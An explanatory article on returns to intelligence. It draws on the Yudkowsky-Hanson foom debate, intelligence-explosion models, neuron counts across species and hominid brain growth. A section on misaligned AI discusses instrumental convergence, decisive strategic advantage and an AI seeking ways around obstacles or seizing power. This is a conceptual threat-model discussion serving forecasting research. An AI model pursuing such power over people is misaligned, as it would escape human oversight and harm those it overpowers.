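# Evolution, brains and corporations as evidence about returns to intelligence

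## What are returns to intelligence, and why look for them in brains and firms?

Returns to intelligence are the extra achievements that a mind or group of minds gains from a given increase in its cognitive ability. The idea comes from economics, where a farmer's return on fertiliser is the extra wheat that one more sack produces. Returns diminish if each equal increase in the input yields less than the one before, stay constant if it yields the same, and increase if it yields more. Economists often express the relation as an elasticity, the percentage change in output for a one per cent change in input. An elasticity of 0.5 means that one per cent more fertiliser brings half a per cent more wheat.

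Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how large the returns to intelligence are. If they stay high well above the human level, an AI somewhat smarter than its makers could soon outclass them in science, commerce and war, but if they shrink, the same AI would be more like an additional capable colleague. Nobody has yet observed a mind that far exceeds people in every field, so forecasters rely on evidence from animal brains, human evolution, the spread of culture, firms, the record of invention, and current AI systems. These comparisons disagree, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

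### From resources to power

People often use the phrase "returns to intelligence" without separating three steps: turning resources into cognitive ability, ability into achievements, and achievements into power over others.

Resources are whatever a mind consists of or runs on, such as neurons, computing power or, for a group, people. Chess programs show how resources turn into ability, and why hardware alone is a poor guide to it. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) observes that each doubling of a fixed program's computing power adds about the same amount to the depth of its search. It also seems to add about the same number of points to the program's Elo rating, the standard score of playing strength. Better programming did far more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion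 Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second. Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 on about a fifth of that computing power.

Ability then has to produce a result, such as a proof, a medicine or a profit. In mathematics, the speed of thought is nearly the only limit on progress. In high-energy physics and astronomy, researchers have to wait for accelerators and telescopes. Yudkowsky writes that doubling the speed of all the astronomers might just make them "twice as frustrated about telescope time".

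Power over others depends on their means of resisting it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race between states to build superintelligence, argues that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage only if its AI could undermine a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. Otherwise, the winner could lead in every science and still be unable to dictate terms to that rival.

An invented example shows how the steps combine. A drug company buys ten times as much computing power and its AI researchers think ten times as fast, so returns from resources to ability are steep. Each project used to take ten months, five of thinking and five of trials that run at the pace of living cells. Thinking now takes half a month, so a project takes five and a half months and output rises 1.8-fold. Another tenfold increase in computing power brings the total gain to 1.98-fold, but no amount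 can double output, because the trials still take five months. If the company began with one per cent of its industry's output, the first increase raises its share to about 1.8 per cent. The returns therefore look large when measured by thinking speed and very small when measured by market share.

The trials are the bottleneck, a slow input that limits the whole process no matter how plentiful the other inputs are. If the trials took half as long, the fast-thinking company would finish in three months instead of five and a half, which is more time than it could save by buying more computers.

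Researchers disagree about how much the weakest step limits the result. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sketches a formula that gives thinking a weight of 0.7 and lets it partly substitute for physical work. Ten times the thinking then yields about five times the research effort, and more thinking keeps increasing that effort without limit. The last step can also turn a modest lead into a large one. If the drug company is in a patent race, it wins the entire prize by finishing in five and a half months while its rivals take ten.

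Whether returns look steep or flat depends on the scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, a player's odds of winning. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its progress is linear on the Elo scale, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by ten each time. We can't tell from the games themselves which scale is right. Patents, sales and surviving offspring come in units that people can count, but ability mostly does not, so a finding of "diminishing returns" to brain size or computing power is hard to interpret without knowing the scale.

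### The reinvestment loop

Some gains from intelligence can be used to produce more intelligence, which is called cognitive reinvestment. For example, a better computer chip or AI training method lets its makers think more effectively about the next one. Cognitive reinvestment is why returns to intelligence might compound.

The idea that machines could surpass human intelligence is about as old as computing. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, traces it to Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers. The statistician I. J. Good, once Turing's colleague, wrote of an "explosion" in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). His best-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any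 person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good considered this unquestionable, but his argument shows only that a loop exists, not that each trip round it gains as much as the last. Yudkowsky quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the missing premise, the "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence yields a proportional increase in the intelligence of the systems one can then design.

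Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson centred a debate on that gap in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the exchange. ("Foom" is slang for very fast self-improvement.) Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that would use its tools to improve its tools in secret until it could suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor to believe the plan. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools that would help build better ones. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, and that a small team with a few brilliant ideas cannot supply them.

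Yudkowsky answered that the loop had been too weak. He thought the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next effort explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. The reply has some force, since a computer mouse doesn't change its user's brain. But it also means that Engelbart's failure isn't evidence about AI, and the two disagreed in large part about whether past cases are a fair guide at all.

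### The nuclear pile

In 2013 Yudkowsky tried to state the question more exactly by starting with a simpler process, a nuclear chain reaction. A neutron that strikes a uranium atom can split it and release more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The factor *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is 0.5, then 100 neutrons produce 50, those produce 25, and the total never passes 200. If *k* is 0.9, the total approaches 1,000. The total stays within 1/(1 − *k*) times the starting number as long as *k* is below one. There is no such limit when *k* is above one. If *k* is 1.1, 100 neutrons become about 11,700 after fifty rounds.

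On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team at the University of Chicago took a pile of uranium and graphite bricks across that line. They drew out a neutron-absorbing rod six inches at a time, and after each step the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It did, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

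For that pile, *k* was 1.0006. The reaction was slow enough to control only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are released late, by the decay of fission products. Counting only prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, *k* was 0.9946. If prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

So the speed of growth depends on both how much each round adds and how long it takes. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. In AI research it might be seconds for a program that rewrites its own instructions, months for training a new model, and decades for replacing the machines that print advanced chips. Ord proves that if a round can never take less than some minimum time, ability cannot become infinite by any finite date, however much each round adds. Growth could still be extraordinarily fast, but Ord expects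 it to level off eventually for lack of better hardware, better training data or further room to improve.

Yudkowsky uses terms from the nuclear pile to describe three scenarios, but he does not claim that minds behave like uranium. Unlike the bricks in the pile, which do not look for a way around the cadmium rod, a capable AI might look for a way around an obstacle.

If *k* is below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Most hard problems involve searching an enormous space of possibilities, so ten times the work might add only one unit of performance. In this scenario, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it does less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. A million copies achieve only slightly more than one, and life continues mostly as before.

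If *k* is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy already behaves roughly this way, as people reinvest the gains from their discoveries and output grows exponentially. In an intelligence combustion, AIs join in gradually, each contributing only a small share of the total, and growth speeds up while leaving people some time to react. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year.

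The "intelligence explosion" requires a prompt *k* well above one. Humans have never been able to use the gains from agriculture or science to get larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own equivalents of these immediately, by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, without waiting for a new chip factory. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI then works out how proteins fold, orders custom-made ones by email and uses them to build molecular factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, but no such factories have followed. This hardly refutes the scenario, since AlphaFold is a narrow system that was not designed to build any, but it does show that an ability may not be enough to produce the achievement people expect from it.

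Nobody has measured *k* for AI, and it need not stay constant as ability rises. Yudkowsky thinks an explosion is more likely, mainly because of the evidence from human evolution.

### Better, faster and more

Extra resources can improve thinking by making each thought better, so that a mind understands what it could not before. They can also make the same thoughts come faster or add more thinkers of the same kind.

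Adding more thinkers does not always make up for their being less capable. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects that the standard economic model of research implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against a World Team that chose its moves by vote. More than fifty thousand people took part at least once, and about five thousand voted on a typical move. The team played far above the level of its best individual members but lost after four months and sixty-two moves. Yudkowsky first took this as evidence of how badly human minds combine, then conceded that the evidence was weaker than it looked, because Kasparov had been reading the team's discussion forum.

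Speed matters most when steps have to happen in order. Nobody could have invented the jet aircraft before the engine, and hiring twice as many engineers would not have changed that. A mind running a million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in about 31 seconds, but it would still have to wait for its experiments to finish.

These differences limit what we can learn from each comparison. Firms and research fields are mostly evidence about the effect of adding people, while brains and evolution are better evidence about the effect of better thinking. Almost nothing in history isolates the effect of speed, because human neurons have always run at the same pace. An AI developer might increase the number of workers, the quality of their thinking and their speed all at once. Ord notes that many recent models of an intelligence explosion are really models of a "labour explosion",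 in which software becomes cheaper to run and the number of human-level workers grows rapidly, but none of them gets smarter.

### Misaligned AI and decisive advantage

What an AI does with its abilities depends on its goals, so high returns to intelligence are not bad in themselves. A misaligned AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) identifies the instrumental convergence thesis as the usual reason for fearing such an AI. According to this thesis, energy, materials and greater ability help with almost any goal, so an AI could come into conflict with people without hating them.

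Whether it would win such a conflict depends on its power over others. A decisive advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014) and sets the standard at complete world domination. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same position for a state as a "strategic monopoly" on power. The threshold changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction. An AI that could wreck civilisation, and itself along with it, would not have a decisive advantage in this sense.

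In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) hosted an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on how big a lead one team would need over the rest of the world. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete everyone else. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold rise would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Another participant thought the requirement was too high, because an AI that could steal, or that needed to beat only the armies, would not have to match the whole economy.

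Speed complicates the estimate. Takeoff is AI forecasters' term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes takeoff from diffusion, the spread of new abilities through the economy. If takeoff were fast and diffusion slow, outsiders would see little sign of what was happening inside a laboratory.

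No single body of evidence covers the whole route from resources to a decisive advantage. The table shows where each one mainly applies.

| Evidence | What researchers can compare | Step it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Brains | Brain size or neuron numbers with performance on tests | Resources to ability |
| Human evolution | Generations of natural selection with growth in brains and skills | Resources to ability |
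| Culture | Size and connectedness of populations with their tools and knowledge | Ability to achievements, and human power over other species |
| Firms | Number of workers with output and market share | Resources to achievements, and achievements to power |
| Inventions | Research effort with the pace of discovery | Ability to achievements, and reinvestment |
| AI systems | Computing power and software with test scores and research output | Resources to ability, and reinvestment |

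## Do bigger brains think better?

Among closely related species, those with bigger brains usually do better on tests of memory and problem-solving. The link is much weaker between distantly related groups. Elephants and whales have heavier brains than people, and ravens, whose brains weigh about 14 grams, match great apes on at least one kind of test. Brains are still the most direct evidence on how resources turn into ability, because researchers can measure an animal's brain and test its abilities.

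Biologists long accounted for the elephant's large brain by correcting for body size. The encephalization quotient (EQ) divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. People score 7 to 8, far above any other species. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) point out in *The elephant brain in numbers* that the African elephant scores 1.3, the same as a squirrel, and that capuchin monkeys score higher than the great apes, which are the more flexible thinkers. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel proposed counting neurons instead of correcting for body size.

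### Counting neurons

The older way of counting brain cells, stereology, extrapolates from thin slices of tissue to the whole brain, so the count is wrong if the slices are unrepresentative. Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent avoided this problem by turning the brain into a liquid. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The researchers cut the brain into blocks and grind each one in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei floating in the liquid. They add a dye that makes DNA glow, shake the liquid to spread the nuclei evenly, and count the glowing dots in four tiny samples. Each cell has one nucleus, so scaling the count up to the full volume gives the number of cells. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons then shows what share of the cells are neurons.

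By this method, the average human brain has 86 billion neurons. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer most closely associated with reasoning and planning. Herculano-Houzel is best known for concluding that these numbers are ordinary for a primate brain of that size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain fits every scaling rule her group had found for primates, including the ratio of cortical neurons to neurons elsewhere in the brain. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016) reports that the prefrontal region, which is often proposed as what sets people apart, has about 8 per cent of the cortical neurons in both humans and other primates.

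In mammals other than primates, neurons get larger as the brain gains more of them, so brain mass rises much faster than the number of neurons. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues give exponents that imply that a primate brain with ten times as many neurons is about 13 times as heavy, while another mammal's is about 20 times as heavy. A typical non-primate with a 2.7-kilogram brain, nearly twice the mass of a human's, would have only about 39 billion neurons.

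If the human brain is a standard primate brain with more neurons, then more of the same tissue may have been enough to turn an ape's abilities into a person's, and returns to brain size would seem very high. But cell counts don't show how the cells connect, and two brains with the same number of neurons in the same proportions could still be wired differently. The finding counts against an oversized prefrontal region as the explanation of human ability, but it is far from enough to show that size explains everything.

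The neuron counts are also rough. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, lists three studies of the human cortex with average counts of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. In each study, some people had about twice as many neurons as others.

### Elephants, whales and birds

Herculano-Houzel had proposed that mental ability best tracks the combined number of neurons in the cortex and the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The African elephant was a hard case for this proposal. Her team found 257 billion neurons in the brain of one adult male, three times the human number, so the proposal implied that elephants should think better than people. However, 97.5 per cent of those neurons were in the cerebellum, where they may be used for the trunk or for the elephant's very low-pitched calls. The cortex had only 5.6 billion, although it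 was twice the mass of a human one.

Herculano-Houzel and colleagues concluded that cortical neurons are the ones that matter for thinking. That is plausible, but they chose this measure after seeing the elephant result, so that result isn't independent evidence for it.

Whales could have refuted the revised version. Stereological studies had credited the minke whale with about 13 billion cortical neurons and the pilot whale with over 37 billion, more than twice the human figure. Herculano-Houzel's group had predicted from the brains of related land mammals that even the pilot whale would have only around 3 billion. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues then applied the soup method to half the brain of one minke whale and doubled the result to get 3.2 billion. Half of one brain is weak evidence for a fourfold correction. The team suspects that the earlier studies sampled too little tissue. The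 two methods can agree, as they did when another group tried both on the visual cortex of a single chimpanzee.

Birds pose the opposite problem, because they seem too clever for the size of their brains. Part of the explanation is that their neurons are densely packed. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of similar mass (Chappell 2016, *Bird brains*). Birds also have a larger share of their neurons in the forebrain. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that parrots have 1.6 neurons in the pallium, the bird counterpart of the cortex, for each one in the cerebellum. The figure for mammals is 0.26. In the table below, the bird counts come from *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (Olkowicz et al. 2016), and the chimpanzee's cortical count comes from *Total Number of Neurons,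 Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News 2016). The chimpanzee's total is an estimate.

| Animal | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex (pallium in birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 0.4 kg | about 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2.7 kg | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
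| Blue-and-yellow macaw | about 20 g | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Raven | about 14 g | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |

Humans rank first by number of cortical neurons. Elephants have almost as many as chimpanzees and more than four times as many as ravens. Researchers have to test the animals to find out whether this ranking reflects how well they think.

### Tests across species

An animal may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or because it is frightened, uninterested in the food or unable to grip the apparatus. To reduce this problem, Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, pooled many kinds of test, since no one of these other causes is likely to affect them all. They collected published results on 24 genera of non-human primates, from 30 procedures covering nine kinds of problem, such as working a piece of food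 off a bent wire or choosing which of several crossing strings led to food. Some genera did better than others across the different kinds of problem, and the great apes did best.

In 2007 Deaner, van Schaik and two colleagues compared these overall scores with eight measures of brain size. Total brain size and total neocortex size (the neocortex is most of the cortex) both predicted the scores well, but the measures that corrected for body size did not. Deaner still saw a case for some correction. He noted in *Bigger Is Smarter!*, Grand Valley State University's announcement of the results, that men generally have larger brains than women without any consistent difference in IQ, so some of the extra tissue probably runs a larger body.

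In *The evolution of self-control*, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) tested 567 animals from 36 species on two simple tasks. In the first, an animal learned to find food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. Going back to the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to reach into the open end of an opaque tube for food. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube, and the animal had to go to the end again instead of grabbing at the food it could see. Absolute brain volume predicted success better than anything else they tried.

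That result has not held up well outside primates. A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, points out that the link with brain size was significant among monkeys and apes but absent among other mammals. Monkeys and apes were also the only group to beat chance on the first task. The other groups were small (three species of bird, for instance), so the reanalysis can't exclude a weaker link in them.

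Crows did better on the tube task than their brain volume predicted. In *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016) found that all three species performed as well as great apes. Among birds, larger brains still went with better scores. So brain size predicts performance within each group, but the same amount of brain goes with much better performance in some groups than in others. The gap between ravens and chimpanzees is smaller when measured in neurons, but a raven's 1.2 billion are still only about a fifth of a chimpanzee's.

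It is also doubtful that the tube task measures self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* argues that MacLean's results give no insight into how self-control evolved. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, use the term only when an animal gives something up to get what it prefers, such as by waiting for a better reward. They reviewed 143 papers and found that the common tests often lack validity and reliability. An animal may bump into the clear tube because it has never encountered a transparent surface.

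A more basic worry is that larger brains may go with higher test scores without causing them, because a larger brain also processes more input from the senses and plans more complicated movements. Fish strengthened this worry by doing as well as primates on several tests. Song, Heldstab and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor Complexity and Cognition as Predictors of Primate Brain Size*, reject the argument from fish, but they also find that brain size predicts primates' sensory, motor and cognitive abilities about equally well. Thinking seems to have grown along with seeing and handling things, and nobody knows how much of the extra brain tissue each one uses.

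### A curve or a ranking?

Deaner's data are rankings, so they can't show how much ability each addition to a brain brings, which is what forecasters want to know. In one of the bent-wire studies, macaques came first, followed by guenons, woolly monkeys, capuchins and lemurs. The macaques would have ranked first whether they had solved twice as many problems as the guenons or only a few more. The same ranking is therefore compatible with a steep, flat or S-shaped curve relating ability to brain size. A statistical model can turn many such rankings into numerical scores, but the gaps between the scores reflect how consistently one genus beats another, much like Elo ratings in chess.

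Memory tests produce percentage scores. In *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates*, van Schaik, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) used results from 421 animals of 41 species. An experimenter hid food under one of three identical cups and let the animal choose after 0, 15 or 30 seconds. Species with larger brains did better, but encephalization quotient (EQ), which is brain size relative to that expected for body size, did not predict performance. Brain size predicted performance almost perfectly among the 11 species with at least ten animals tested.

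On their fitted line for those species, each doubling of brain mass adds about eight percentage points to the score. A 40-gram brain scores about 56 per cent and a 400-gram brain about 82 per cent. Going from 40 to 80 grams adds as much as going from 200 to 400, so each extra gram adds less than the last. Chess programs gain from extra computing power in much the same way.

This is about as close as the animal evidence comes to a returns curve, but it is still a rough one. Guessing gets 33 per cent right, and no animal can score above 100. The line reaches 100 at a brain of about two kilograms, so the test could not detect any further ability. Below about six grams, the line predicts scores worse than guessing. The size of the return also depends on the scale used. An animal with ten times the brain makes about one and a half times as many correct choices, but its odds of choosing correctly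 are between three and four times as good.

The test may not mostly measure memory. Among the 11 well-sampled species, those with bigger brains did better even with no delay, when there was almost nothing to remember. Longer delays lowered scores by about the same amount regardless of brain size. The larger-brained animals may just have been paying more attention.

### The ladder from insects to humans

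Some AI forecasters compare animals by their overall abilities instead of their test results. In an interview on the *80,000 Hours* podcast, Paul Christiano described a sequence from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with brain size increasing roughly tenfold at each step. If computing power works like neurons, each tenfold increase in it should add about as much to an AI's abilities as one of these steps adds to an animal's. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, so the gap between the two would be only half a step.

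The ladder is useful for showing that large differences in ability go with differences in scale that engineers can match, but it has some obvious problems as a measure. Elephants rank above humans on it. A brown bear has several times as many neurons as a dog, but Science News Explores' *Dog wins tally of nerve cells in the outer wrinkles* reports that the bear's cortex has only about 250 million, roughly as many as a cat's, while a golden retriever's has 623 million. The order of dog and bear therefore depends on whether one counts all neurons or only those in the cortex. "Dog-level" is also hard to define for something without a dog's body. The AI researchers Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris suggested that it should mean a network that would do about as well as a dog if it replaced the dog's brain, but such a network might be superhuman at other things.

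The more serious objection is that size and wiring changed together. Neurons in the elephant's cortex are, on average, 10 to 40 times larger than those in other mammals' cortices. Parrots have an exceptionally large relay between the forebrain and the cerebellum, unlike other birds. Comparing species with different brain sizes therefore also means comparing different designs, like comparing Deep Blue with a later chess program and attributing the whole difference to hardware. If evolution improved the wiring as brains grew, these comparisons overstate the returns to size alone.

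AI developers improve their designs too, so defenders can argue that a measure mixing size and design is the right one. That argument would be fair if AI designs improved as much per tenfold increase in computing power as brain designs did per tenfold increase in neurons, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

### Differences within a species

Comparing members of one species keeps brain design nearly constant. In people, the link between brain size and test scores is real but small. Gideon Nave and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, used brain scans of 13,608 British adults and found a correlation of 0.19 between brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test. (A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.) At that level, brain volume accounts for under 4 per cent of the variation in scores. Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2022) combined 86 studies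 with more than 26,000 participants and concluded that most reasonable estimates of the correlation fall in the mid-0.20s.

A correlation like this could arise because well-off families have both better-fed children and better schools. James Lee and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, tested this by comparing siblings, who share their parents and most of their upbringing. Earlier sibling studies, with fewer than 100 people each, had found no tendency for the sibling with the larger brain to score higher. With 1,022 people, Lee's team found a within-family correlation of 0.18 after correcting for measurement error. In a second sample of 2,698 people, for whom they used head circumference, it was 0.19. Family background therefore can't fully explain the link, and some causal effect of size is likely. But siblings differ in their genes and illnesses,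 and either could affect both brain size and wiring.

Brain volume typically varies between people by about a tenth, so a correlation of 0.19 between volume and IQ means that a brain a tenth larger goes with a score about three points higher on average. A chimpanzee's brain is about 70 per cent smaller than a person's. If the human relation held that far down, the loss would be roughly 20 to 40 points, depending on whether the effect is constant per gram or per percentage change in size. But people who score 60 or 80 can talk, unlike any chimpanzee. Either returns to size are much steeper between species than within one, or most of the difference between people and chimpanzees comes from something else. The extrapolation is crude, since it runs far outside the range of healthy human brains, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that size alone explains the difference.

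Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial selection on relative brain size in the guppy*, bred some lines of guppies from parents with large brains for their body size and others from parents with small ones. After two generations, the brains of the two groups differed in size by about 9 per cent. The researchers then trained the fish to tell two symbols from four to get food, and large-brained females learned this better than small-brained ones. A later study of guppies bred this way found that the number of neurons had changed along with brain size.

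This experiment is much better evidence of cause than a comparison between wild species. But it tested only one fairly simple task, and breeding for size may have altered other features of the brain. The large-brained guppies also had smaller guts, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and produced 19 per cent fewer offspring in their first brood. Because of these disadvantages, natural selection could keep a species' brain small even if a larger one would think better.

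## What does the growth of hominid brains show about returns?

A large brain uses a lot of energy and slows reproduction, yet brains in the human line have roughly tripled in size over the past four million years. Yudkowsky takes this growth as evidence that returns to intelligence did not diminish sharply on the way from apes to people. If the benefits of extra thinking had soon become too small to justify the energy, natural selection would have favored other uses for it. But brains can also grow because food becomes richer or rivals become smarter, and growth for either reason would be weak evidence about what a smarter machine could achieve.

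### The fossil record

Hominids, the human line since its split from the chimpanzee line, go back about seven million years. Brains don't fossilise, so researchers measure the space inside the skull. They used to make a cast of that space and measure how much water it displaced, but now they often use CT scans. The two methods can give different results. One skull from Java measured 870 millilitres by water displacement and 959 by scan. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the averages in the table. Chimpanzees today average 405 millilitres.

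| Species | Average volume | Range | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* (about 7 million years ago) | 360–370 ml | – | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* (3.9 to 3 million years ago) | 446 ml | 387–550 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 ml | 509–687 ml | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 ml | 780–1,225 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 ml | 1,165–1,325 ml | 6 |
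| Neanderthals | 1,415 ml | 1,172–1,740 ml | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene (before about 11,700 years ago) | 1,499 ml | 1,285–1,775 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 ml | 1,250–1,730 ml | over 500 |

Tattersall and colleagues describe the growth of hominid brains as irregular and find it in at least three separate branches of *Homo*. Brain size also fits poorly with some achievements it might explain. Australopiths, early hominids with brains little bigger than a chimpanzee's, were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, and their brains did not grow noticeably as a result. Much later, *Homo floresiensis* made sophisticated tools on the island of Flores with a brain of about 430 millilitres, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*.

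Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used 285 skulls to ask whether brains grew mainly when new species appeared or over the lifetime of each species. To allow for uncertain dates, body weights and species labels, they ran the analysis on a thousand versions of the data and the family tree. They found that brains grew within species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. They got the same result when they regrouped the disputed fossils. This matters because Tattersall and colleagues complain that researchers in their field habitually lump distinct species together, which makes change look smoother than it was. The body weight data are weaker, because 184 of the skulls had no weight estimate and the team had to draw one from similar fossils.

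*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports accelerating growth in brain size relative to body size. This doesn't by itself show increasing returns, because skull volume is an input to thinking and not a measure of it. Selection pressure on intelligence may also have risen, meaning that differences in intelligence came to have a larger effect on the number of surviving offspring. Brain growth could then have accelerated even if returns were constant.

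### The marginal-fitness argument

Yudkowsky starts from how an animal's body divides its energy among the brain, the immune system and everything else. If an extra unit of energy would lead to more surviving offspring when spent on the immune system than on the brain, animals that shifted energy to the immune system would out-reproduce the rest. The shift would continue until the last unit spent on either brought the same gain, and brain size settles at that balance.

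The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Yudkowsky imagines a mutation that lets a smaller brain do the same thinking on 19 per cent. If more thinking would bring little benefit, the brain should shrink, leaving the saved energy for the rest of the body. If more thinking is still valuable, the brain should grow, because each unit of energy it uses now produces more thinking.

Hominid brains became better designed and also larger, about four times the size of a chimpanzee's by Yudkowsky's figures. He concludes that the better designs must have raised the marginal return on brain tissue, which is the gain from adding a little more of it. More efficient light bulbs can have a similar effect. A household that already has all the light it wants will spend less on electricity, but one that had too little light may add so many lamps that its bill goes up, which economists call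 the Jevons paradox.

Suppose each gram of brain reduces fitness by the same amount, and the benefit of thinking rises with the square root of the amount of thinking, so that four times the thinking brings twice the benefit. If a new design doubles the thinking done by each gram, the best brain size doubles. Suppose instead that returns are logarithmic, so that each doubling of thinking adds the same benefit, as extra computing power does for a chess program's rating. The new design then leaves the best brain size unchanged. If returns diminish faster than that, the best size falls. So if the fitness lost per gram stayed the same, growing brains rule out logarithmic returns or worse, but are compatible with returns that diminish more gently.

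The benefit in this calculation combines two returns, which Yudkowsky separates. The cognitive return is the extra thinking that a bigger brain provides, and the fitness return is the extra offspring that better thinking provides. Either can fail without the other. A bigger brain might add little thinking if one part scaled badly and held back the rest, and an animal that could already outwit all its prey might get no more food by becoming cleverer. John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child. Sustained brain growth suggests that both returns were substantial, but it doesn't show how large either was. For AI, the cognitive return is mainly what matters, because a machine's success doesn't depend on having offspring.

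Yudkowsky accepts that the argument provides very little quantitative information. He draws the more modest conclusion that going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take a hundredfold increase in brain size. This counts against the view that each noticeable gain in intelligence needs vastly more hardware. But as with living species, brain design changed along with size, so the effect of hardware alone remains unknown.

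### Cheaper brains and longer lives

Brain size depends on how much fitness an animal loses by carrying brain tissue, as well as on the benefits. In the square-root example, halving the loss per gram quadruples the best brain size without any improvement in design. With logarithmic returns, halving the loss doubles the best size. A smaller loss per gram could therefore have produced much of the growth that Yudkowsky attributes to more valuable thinking.

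Diet is a plausible reason for such a fall. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) summarises the expensive-tissue hypothesis, which holds that richer food allowed the gut to shrink and so freed energy for the brain. The large-brained guppies had smaller guts, which is some evidence for this trade-off.

The economist Arthur Robson points to death rates instead. According to the economics website Econlib, he argues that parents recover their investment in a slow-growing child with a big brain only if the child lives long enough to use that brain. If early hominids died as young as chimpanzees do, hunter-gatherer parents could not have recovered that investment. When mortality fell, a large brain became a better investment even if it worked no better than before.

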